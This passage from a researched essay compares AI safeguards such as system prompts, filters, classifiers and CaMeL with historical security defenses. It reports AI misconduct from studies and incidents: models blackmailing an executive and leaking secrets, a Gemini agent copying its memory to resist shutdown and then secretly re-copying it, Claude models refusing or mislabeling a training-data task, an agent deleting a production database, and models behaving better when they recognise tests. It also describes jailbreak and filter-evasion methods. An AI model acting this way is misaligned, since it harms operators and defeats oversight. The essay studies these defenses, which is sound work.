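Because language models do not separate instructions from data, prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterized query, which prevents SQL injection. David C thinks comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect a similar fix. They may mistake a well-formatted prompt, with the untrusted text marked, for that fix.

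He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can normally fix such a program by making it check who is asking, but a language model can't reliably make that check.

A developer should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and consider the worst he could do with its tools. David C still sees some value in marking untrusted text, which makes attacks harder. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker usually needs several tries. The long tests support this advice. The sandwich defense lasted 277 rounds, or about 2,770 messages, and a company that noticed a customer sending hundreds of suspicious messages could have closed the account long before the defense failed. Monitoring helps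 less against someone who practices on his own copy of the product and then sends the victim a single email.

One can accept his account of how models work and still be more hopeful than he is. People also read instructions and data with the same eyes, yet they seldom obey an order in a letter addressed to somebody else. Training might make models similarly hard to fool. *GitInject* (2026), a study of AI agents that review changes to software, offers a little support for this. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models it tested, resisted instructions hidden in configuration files that older models had followed. But *GitInject* tried only two such attacks per model and describes the result as an observation, not a trend. GPT-5.4 is also one of the models that gave up all its credentials within ten rounds.

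### Restraining the model's own conduct

Developers also use system prompts to stop a model from doing harm when nobody is trying to manipulate it. The definition of a broken defense fits this use poorly because there may be no attacker. The value of the instructions here depends on how often the model disobeys them and how bad the result is.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a set of experiments from June 2025, put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In the main scenario, the system prompt told the model to promote American interests. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model with one that had opposite goals, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs. In another scenario, a supposed competitor asked for confidential blueprints, and Opus 4 leaked them at the same rate.

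The researchers then added three rules to the prompt. The model was not to endanger human safety, use personal affairs as leverage, or disclose confidential information outside the company.

| Harmful act by Claude Opus 4 | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 96% | 37% |
| Leaking the blueprints | 96% | 75% |

The rules named the exact behavior, but the model still did it in more than a third of runs in one case and three quarters in the other.

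Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers searched for situations in which Claude models behaved badly and closed off the harmless ways to reach the goal. At the time, they knew of no such behavior in real use. The models almost never misbehaved when there was no threat of replacement and no conflicting goal.

Other parts of the experiment suggest that system prompts strongly influence behavior. When the researchers tested Opus 4 with eight different goals and no threat of replacement, it leaked the blueprints in 2% to 84% of runs, depending on the goal. The rate was lowest for a goal that put ethical principles first. A prohibition may therefore fail partly because another sentence in the same prompt gives the model a reason to ignore it. Anthropic advises caution about strongly instructing a model to pursue a particular goal, and following that advice may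 do more good than adding another rule.

Newer Claude models do much better on the blackmail test because of their training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. In one experiment, training on examples of good behavior in similar situations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%.

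Some of the improvement may come from models recognizing the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) mentions that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing an evaluation.

Lynch and colleagues also found new cases of models disobeying written instructions. In one simulation, an agent running on Google's Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began the shutdown, the agent copied its memory files to a public website and asked readers to save them. When told to remove the copy, it removed the visible request to readers and secretly made another copy. The researchers were looking for striking failures, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often.

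A more controlled experiment measured how much clearer instructions help. Researchers asked Claude models to label records in which another Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the researchers wrote in the prompt that developers would use records with that label to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. This fell to 6.7% when the researchers added a definition of "non-compliant" that explicitly included ethical refusals.

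However, the clearer definition did not get Mythos Preview to do the task in most cases. It gave no valid label in another 75.6% of cases, usually because it refused, and labeled about 18% correctly. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same definition, labeled 92.2% correctly. A precise instruction can evidently remove a misunderstanding or a convenient loophole, but its effect varies among models that object to the task.

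### A deleted database

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. It was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it on its own.

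A single request to Railway, which hosted the data, deleted the database and its backups. The sequence took nine seconds and disrupted PocketOS for more than 30 hours, though PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Fortune (2025) had described a similar accident the previous July, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live data during a declared freeze on changes.

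Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, put more of the blame on the surrounding systems than on the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* lists the weaknesses he pointed out. The access token had such broad permissions that an agent working on a test system could reach the live one. Railway, his supplier, deleted everything without asking for confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data. Crane had an interest in blaming Railway, but he was probably right about what to fix. A token with narrower permissions would have contained the mistake whatever the model decided, and would have done the same if an employee had made it.

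### Limiting what the model can do

Permission limits work because a program outside the model enforces them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an administrator can withhold a tool from the model entirely or block particular commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code allows.

A blocklist stops only the commands on it. A rule against the standard command for deleting files would not have saved PocketOS, because the agent deleted the database with a request to another company's servers. Removing the agent's access to the live system would have prevented the deletion. OWASP recommends dividing a job among several agents when its parts need different levels of access, and giving each agent only the access its part requires.

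An online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista produced the rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. David C's advice about models that read strangers' email applies this rule.

Permissions can't prevent a model from misusing an ability its job requires. The model in the blackmail experiment had to be able to send email, and no simple rule distinguishes a threatening message from an ordinary one. Anthropic recommends requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions. This is an effective safeguard if such actions are rare, but a person who gets forty requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

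### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, restricts what untrusted text can influence. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email her accountant the total of her latest invoice. A planning model sees this request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the total and sends it to the accountant. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send her bank details to a stranger, the assistant does not send them, because the program has no step that does this.

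Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. When a value from an untrusted source is about to go somewhere sensitive, the software can block the action or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot explains. Willison (2025) welcomed the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after seeing "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years.

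The invoice can still contain a false total. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks of this kind, which corrupt the data an agent uses instead of giving it new instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defense and 25.0% with CaMeL's two models alone. Adding rules about where untrusted values could go lowered the rate only to 23.1%. No attack succeeded against the strictest version, which also tracked indirect influence, such as untrusted text determining which of two steps the program takes. But according to the paper, a complete set of rules is much harder to write for real applications than for a test.

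Researchers disagree about how much useful work CaMeL prevents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest on AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that, in a rerun, CaMeL blocked every attack when the rules were on but suffered a "utility collapse". With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models.

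*INFUSE* (2026) reports less favorable results for the whole approach. It tested a simplified version of CaMeL and another permission system, Progent, on agents that type commands into a computer. Neither clearly reduced attacks, and Progent cut the number of tasks completed by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The study limits this conclusion to its own adaptations of these systems. Meta-SecAlign, a training method that Nasr and colleagues had beaten with adaptive attacks, was the only added defense that helped.

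The loss of usefulness therefore seems to depend mainly on how strict the rules are and how well they suit the job. A developer who cites the security of a strict version of CaMeL and the usefulness of a loose one is combining results that no single version has achieved.

Some tasks remain unsafe under any such design. If a user asks an assistant to pay whatever bill is in a file, the file is supposed to determine the payment, and the software can't verify that the bill is legitimate. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently designed systems all have trouble with cases like this. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes another group of researchers who openly accept that their designs deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. That restriction is reasonable for a program that sorts invoices, but hard to accept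 for a company selling a general assistant.

### Why developers still write instructions

Developer documentation in 2026 still recommends safety instructions. Microsoft's *Safety system messages* advises customers on writing them, and Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* offers ready-made ones that developers can select from a list. Microsoft warns that attackers can bypass these messages and that they work best as one layer among several.

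The best reason to keep system-prompt instructions is that they steer ordinary behavior with almost no effort. Microsoft gives the example of an electronics shop's assistant that is instructed to discuss only the shop's products, avoid medical and legal advice, and not compare competitors. A developer can't express "avoid medical advice" as a permission setting, but can write it as an instruction in a minute and change it the same afternoon. Retraining a model takes far more data, time and expertise. Most customers who ask about a warranty aren't trying to defeat the instructions, and little harm follows if the assistant occasionally praises a competitor's headphones.

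Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* makes a similar distinction for Claude Code. It describes written instructions as "not a hard enforcement layer" and recommends them for coding style, reminders about handling data and general behavior. It tells administrators to use enforced settings to block tools, commands or files.

Anthropic advises keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably, and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules. A company that adds a sentence after every incident may therefore make its existing instructions less effective. Herley's ratchet could easily apply here, since people are reluctant to delete a safety rule. But a prompt is much easier to test than a password policy. Microsoft recommends keeping a set of ordinary and hostile requests for evaluating each version, and a developer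 could use the same set to check whether removing a rule changes the model's behavior.

Some of the recommended wording also goes beyond steering the model. One of Microsoft's sample instructions tells the model to respect authorization protocols and reveal only what the user has a right to see. OWASP says developers must not delegate this kind of check to the model. The instruction is harmless if other software has already withheld every document the user isn't allowed to read. Developers who have no other check make the same mistake as the bank that left its loan limit to a chatbot.

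## Keyword filters and classifier guardrails

A developer who doesn't trust a model to follow its instructions can add a filter, so that an attacker who persuades the model to ignore its rules still has to get past the filter. Keyword filters have the same faults as web blocklists, along with some new ones. Trained classifiers are replacing them, and the best classifiers have held up much better than most other defenses for language models.

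### What a word list can catch

Before training, developers can use a keyword filter to discard documents that contain a listed word, so the model never learns from them. Once the model is in use, they can apply a keyword filter to users' messages and the model's answers.

A web filter has to catch every text that a browser would run as code, and there are already too many to list. Filtering a language model's input is harder because the model responds to meaning. The same request can be paraphrased, misspelled, or written in slang or any of dozens of languages, and the model can follow far more of these wordings than any list contains. In the long tests by Deep and colleagues, the first defense to fail was an input filter that combined a pattern list with a classifier.

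Word lists also block innocent text, and adding words to a list stops a few more attackers but many more innocent people. For example, a question containing the word "overdose" may come from a nurse, a novelist or a worried parent.

Exact matching works well when the developer wants to stop a particular string, regardless of its meaning. The output check in the same tests looked for known credentials and removed every exact copy. A service can also detect copies of known illegal images, but not new ones, by comparing the hash of each upload with a stored list. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone crops or re-saves the picture, so services also use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture changes slightly.

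Cloud companies still sell word lists. According to Amazon's documentation, Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for AI applications, includes a ready-made profanity list and lets customers add up to 10,000 words or short phrases, such as competitors' names. Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Content Safety says the service's classifiers are enough for most purposes, and that customers can use blocklists for terms that matter to them in particular. These uses are reasonable because missing a term does little harm.

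### Whose pages a word list removed

The best evidence about how keyword filters affect innocent text concerns C4, a large collection of web pages that Google assembled to train language models. Google discarded every page that contained any word from a public list of about 400 "bad words". Employees of Shutterstock, a stock photo company, had compiled the list to filter search suggestions, where wrongly blocking a word does very little harm.

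Dodge, Sap and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 groups by topic (*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021). Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

The list also affected some people's writing much more than others'. The researchers used a program to estimate each page's dialect and found that the filter had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White American English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were especially likely to be removed. When the researchers read 50 such pages for each word, they found nothing offensive or sexual in 36% of those that mentioned "gay" and 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian".

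The dialect program makes mistakes, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Filtering errors are also hard to notice because people whose pages are left out of the training data don't complain, as users can when a chatbot refuses their questions.

### Generating examples from written rules

A classifier processes the whole text, so it can learn to recognize a paraphrased request for a weapon and still let a nurse's legitimate question through. But it needs many labeled examples, and companies have few real examples for rare and dangerous subjects.

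*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generates the examples instead. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not help with. The model may explain high-school chemistry, for example, but may not help purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes requests in each category and answers them. Other steps translate and paraphrase this material or rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks. The researchers add harmless requests from contractors so the classifiers also learn what to let through.

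The researchers train two classifiers on this data. One reads the user's message. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new examples without retraining the main model.

### How the classifiers did in 2025

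Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. They offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak of the first, meaning a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people made serious attempts and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None found one, even when an answer with only half the detail of an unguarded model's counted as a success. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product almost useless.

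Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the second version of the classifiers was practical. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Of 10,000 generated attacks, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Anthropic tested this version only with automated attacks, not human ones.

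In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic pointed out that the demo made attacks easier. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real product it could investigate suspicious users and retrain the classifiers. These points are fair, but a well-funded group could put in the same effort as the winners, so the classifiers alone would not have stopped it. They did make the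 attack take far more effort. By comparison, in Nasr and colleagues' tests of twelve defenses, an automated search typically got past commercial filters in a few dozen queries, although its task was easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal, since a method that works on only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose that goal because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting good help at each of ten steps, the chance of getting it at all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from a textbook or another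 model. The argument for requiring a universal jailbreak is sound for a non-expert working alone, but Willison's concern applies better to a trained chemist stuck on one step.

### A cheaper classifier that reads the model's internal signals

Further testing showed that the 2025 design could miss harm that was visible only when a question and its answer were read together, because it judged them separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer alongside the question. This worked better but used 50% more compute.

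They then reduced the cost with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the numbers the main model computes internally as it writes. At each token, it calculates

p = σ(W·ψ + b),

where ψ is the list of internal numbers, W and b are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The model has already computed ψ, so the probe costs almost nothing. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The decision for those conversations depends on a weighted combination of the two scores.

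| System | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

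A serious weakness here is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new classifiers add about 1% to computation, down from 23.7% before. It also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But the fall is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the older design.

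There is weaker evidence that the final system is also harder to break. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four serious weaknesses instead of one, and a difference that small could be luck. No participant found a universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,700 hours. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. That version had also survived the paid contest.

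### Patches and gaps

In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. Anthropic restored it on 1 July with a new classifier, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

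A score of 99% against one known technique comes from a static test and is weak evidence of how the safeguards will handle the next technique. The government's testers called both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, although the old ones had just let the jailbreak through. A retrained classifier may generalize better than the word-by-word patches of Christey's imaginary supplier, but Anthropic's figure doesn't measure that.

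A classifier also protects only the traffic it checks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Nobody noticed because a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging.

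Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. The gap seems to have done little harm, but a malicious contractor would not have needed a jailbreak. The 2025 bug bounty had exposed a similar, smaller fault, when a programming error let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

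### Why a weak filter can't catch everything

Better training can't remove every weakness. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, for some models, no filter much weaker than the model can block all harmful requests without also blocking ordinary ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In one version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n:

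s = r^(2^t) mod n.

The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut because he knows the two primes that multiply to n. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. If a harmful request is encrypted with s as the key, a model with time for t squarings can read it, but a filter that must finish much sooner can't. Ball and colleagues also show how to make the prompt containing the puzzle look ordinary, so the filter can't catch it by rejecting strange prompts.

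The result assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter uses much less computation than the model and has no access to the model's internals. Commercial filters usually fit this description, because a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive.

However, the theorem concerns a model built to look for a hidden puzzle in every prompt, and it doesn't show that any existing chatbot does this. An attacker normally has to tell an ordinary model how to decode the message, and a filter can look for such instructions. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a filter fails or how much work a typical attacker would need. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* extends the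 result to any filter-based system, which goes further than the proof.

A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers. These can fail even if they are more powerful than the model, but only where the harm is very hard to judge. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. Instructions for making a known poison are easier to judge, because an expert can recognize them.

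Their experiments show that the gap in power also matters in practice. Llama Guard 2, a small filter from Meta, let through 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. When the researchers disguised the prompts in simple ways that a capable model can undo, the filter let through 66% to 88%.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, which Anthropic's probe already has. Anthropic has also tried using the guarded model as the judge. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for possible misuse right after it answers, so the judge is as capable as the model it watches. On Claude Fable 5, this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the most serious, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones.

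Those figures measure agreement with another classifier, which has its own blind spots. A 1% false alarm rate would be too high for automatic blocking, since it is 20 times the refusal rate of the 2026 classifiers, but it is tolerable for choosing which conversations to review. An attacker who has misled the model may also mislead its assessment. Even so, Anthropic says that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

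### What defenses cost ordinary users

Companies that build on open models usually have to use simpler defenses, and some of these do more harm than good. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of eleven defenses on six small open models. The results for one model, Qwen2-7B, show how much the defenses differ.

| Defense | Harmful requests accepted | Ordinary requests refused | Health exam questions correct |
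|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 1.6% | 49% |
| Perplexity check | 14% | 43.3% | 49% |
| Llama Guard | 14% | 3.2% | 15% |
| SmoothLLM | 11% | 3.5% | 48% |
| Self-Defend | 0.5% | 36.6% | 11% |

A perplexity check rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the gibberish that some automated attacks produce. Llama Guard uses a separate model to check the answer. SmoothLLM runs several altered copies of the request and compares the results. Self-Defend has the model check whether a request is harmful before answering.

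The perplexity check refused between 43% and 45% of ordinary requests on all six models, yet stopped almost no harmful ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues still recommend it as a default for general-purpose assistants, because it takes little compute and doesn't lower exam scores. Their own refusal figures are a strong argument against this. Exam questions are presumably written in tidy prose that passes the check, while real users type fragments and make mistakes.

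Self-Defend stopped nearly all harmful requests but would frustrate most customers. SmoothLLM degraded answers less, but it is slow because it runs every request several times. On one model, it raised delay and energy use by more than 400%. The harmful requests were plain, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better against all of these defenses.

Anthropic's classifiers refuse only about one ordinary request in 2,000, but they cover a few narrow subjects, and Anthropic can train them on its own models. A customer who buys a general-purpose filter should measure refusals on their own traffic before relying on it.

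### Are commercial guardrails worth buying?

Sander Schulhoff, who ran an early international prompt injection contest and helped write the twelve-defense study, thinks most companies should not buy guardrails. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he describes a typical sale. A security company attacks the customer's chatbot with an automated tool, which always finds something alarming, and then sells a guardrail to fix it. The guardrail's impressive score comes from testing it on a static list of attacks designed for other systems.

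Schulhoff adds that a chatbot with no access to private data or tools hardly needs a guardrail. Anyone who wants harmful text can go directly to the underlying model, so only the company that makes the model can prevent the harm. An assistant that reads and sends email is a real danger, but he recommends limiting its permissions. Schulhoff sells courses and testing services, so he benefits if companies hire experts instead of buying filters, but his criticism of static tests agrees with the published evidence.

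Some of his other arguments are weaker. He says that a guardrail that stops 99% of attacks still leaves an astronomical number of prompts that work, but what matters is how long an attacker takes to find one. In Cunningham and colleagues' test, the only serious weakness took 30 hours to find. He also reports that guardrails did not discourage people in his contests, but those people had come to break them. Someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse may well give up after a refusal.

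Nasr and colleagues see a limited use for filters in turning away casual users, and even Schulhoff sees some use for very specific guardrails, such as one that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors. But nobody in this dispute has measured how many casual users a filter stops for good, so the benefit is plausible but its size is unknown.

The claim that "guardrails don't work" is also too broad when applied to the model makers' own defenses. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, tested four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026 to measure the cost of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. Part of the explanation for the successes comes from Schulhoff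 himself, who says it is easier to train a model never to discuss a subject than to teach it when it may send an email.

Schulhoff warns that guardrails make their owners overconfident, just as XSS Auditor made some of Google's developers overconfident. The warning matters most when a company buys a guardrail to protect an agent, which is the harder job.

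## What evidence ended each defense, and what would fit AI

Researchers have publicly defeated every kind of defense in this table, but people still use some of them. The first five rows come from computer security and the last three from AI.

| Defense | First sign of weakness | Public demonstration | Formal ban | Last use | Replacement | Who forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 | 2005, attack on paper | 2017, first collision | 2014, new federal signatures | Continues; federal purchases end after 2030 | SHA-2, already available | Browser makers, then federal buyers |
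| RC4 | 2001, biased keystream | 2013, attack on web encryption | 2015, web encryption | Continues where Windows administrators allow it | AES, already available | Browser makers; Microsoft for Windows |
| Secret ciphers A5/2 and TEA1 | A5/2: 1999. TEA1: a leaked 2006 cable | A5/2: 2003. TEA1: 2023 | A5/2: 2004 to 2007, new phones. TEA1: none | A5/2: unknown. TEA1: continues | A5/1 and A5/3; TEA5 to TEA7 | A5/2: GSMA and 3GPP. TEA1: nobody |
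| Browser filters for cross-site scripting | Soon after 2008, bypasses | By 2013, flaws the filters caused | None | About 2021 | Output encoding and CSP, both partial | The browser makers themselves |
| Forced password changes | Before 2010, user surveys | 2010, guessing study | 2025, NIST's guidelines | Continues | Longer passwords or a second login step, partial | NIST, where organizations follow it |
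| Published machine-learning defenses | 2017, ten detectors beaten | 2017 for images, 2025 for language models | None | Continues | Adversarial training, partial | Nobody |
| System-prompt instructions | 2022, users overriding prompts | 2023, leaked prompts | None | Continues | Permission limits, for some uses | Nobody |
| Keyword filters for AI | 2021, innocent pages removed | 2026, pattern list and classifier beaten | None | Continues | Trained classifiers, on narrow subjects | Developers, by choice |

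Public demonstrations did not determine when organizations withdrew a defense. NIST banned SHA-1 from new signatures three years before anyone published a collision, but took 15 years after the guessing study to prohibit forced password changes. The evidence that persuaded them also varied. NIST acted on an estimate of what an attack on SHA-1 would cost. The phone industry moved against A5/2 once an attack could cost operators money. Browser makers dropped RC4 after measurements showed that few connections still needed it, and Google dropped its cross-site scripting filter after comparing the attacks it stopped with the problems it caused.

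SHA-1 and the ciphers had replacements that did the same job, so nobody had to prove that the old defense was worthless. Retirement could still be slow. Windows had supported AES for login tickets for 18 years before Microsoft stopped issuing RC4 tickets by default, and police radios may still use TEA1 although ETSI has finished its successors. The browser filters had no full replacement, but Google and Microsoft removed them because their problems outweighed their benefits.

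Most AI defenses, like the browser filters, have no ready replacement. A permission limit can replace an instruction not to delete the live database, but no setting can replace an instruction to avoid medical advice, and no available filter stops prompt injection as reliably as a parameterized query stops SQL injection. Anyone who wants to retire such a defense has to show how much protection it adds and what problems it causes, which nobody had to do for RC4.

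### Why AI evidence is harder to interpret

Anyone can check a SHA-1 collision by hashing the two files. Anthropic's report *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on Matthew Green's blog, calls this attack extremely easy to verify. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so the researchers can share the code for anyone to confirm that it recovers keys and forges signatures. The other is a faster attack on a shortened version of AES. Such a claim is harder to check, because even if a computer has verified a proof, an expert may need to confirm that it proves the right statement.

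Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may succeed once and then fail nine times. Testing an attack therefore tends to give a success rate rather than a yes or no, and that rate depends on who attacks, how many times they try, and what tools they use.

Someone also has to decide whether an answer was harmful. Company policies use broad phrases such as "harming others". Rando and colleagues found that many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. Non-experts also judge poorly, since few could tell whether bomb instructions would work. It also isn't obvious what counts as an attack. A user who gets a model to repeat a harmful passage he typed himself hasn't found a new weakness.

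AI products also change much faster than cryptographic algorithms. SHA-1 has stayed the same since 1995, so the 2005 estimate of 2^63 steps was still informative in 2017. A company may replace a chatbot's model every few months and adjust its filters more often without telling anyone. If someone cites an attack from last spring, the company can truthfully say that the product has changed, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the change matters. AI test results therefore need a date and a model version, and someone has to repeat the test after each important change. Rapid change also helps defenders. Anthropic had a new classifier running within weeks of the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak, while the phone industry took years to remove A5/2 from new phones.

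Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance the science work on narrow, formally defined problems, as image researchers did when they limited how much an attacker could change each pixel. They acknowledge that a decade of work has not solved even that problem. For practical purposes, it may be enough to choose tests with a visible outcome. For example, a bank record can show whether an assistant sent money to a stranger. Many prompt injections are therefore easier to measure than jailbreaks, where the harm usually lies in the meaning of the answer.

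### Earlier attempts to learn from security

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) draws six lessons from computer security for the safety training of language models. One is that a defender can't win an arms race in a system that mixes commands with data, and should change the system instead. The paper's AI example is a simple, widely known phrase that overrode system prompts on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. Another lesson is that defenders lose if a new attack takes far fewer resources to develop than a new defense.

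They predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers found more principled defenses. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on twelve defenses support this prediction. Anthropic's classifiers are a partial exception, since they made attacks much harder without separating commands from data. But they did this only for a few narrow subjects, and experts still got past some versions.

Malware often checks whether it is running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts use to study it, and behaves harmlessly if it is. Williams-King and colleagues warned that a model might likewise behave well only when it recognizes a test, and researchers have since seen a mild version of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail tests. A low rate of misconduct in a recognizable test is therefore weak evidence that system-prompt instructions meant to restrain a model will work elsewhere.

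For systems whose failure would be catastrophic, Williams-King and colleagues recommend formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. They mention a 400,000-line NASA program. The agency spends about $30 million a year to keep its errors down to 0.01 per thousand lines, or about four in total. An average professional program of that size would have between 6,000 and 20,000 errors.

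Formal proof is difficult to apply to a chatbot because nobody has written a formal specification of "harmful". A proof also covers only the properties that people thought to specify. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code to show, among other things, that it did not leak secrets. The Spectre attack later showed that an attacker could learn secrets by measuring small timing differences, which the proof did not cover.

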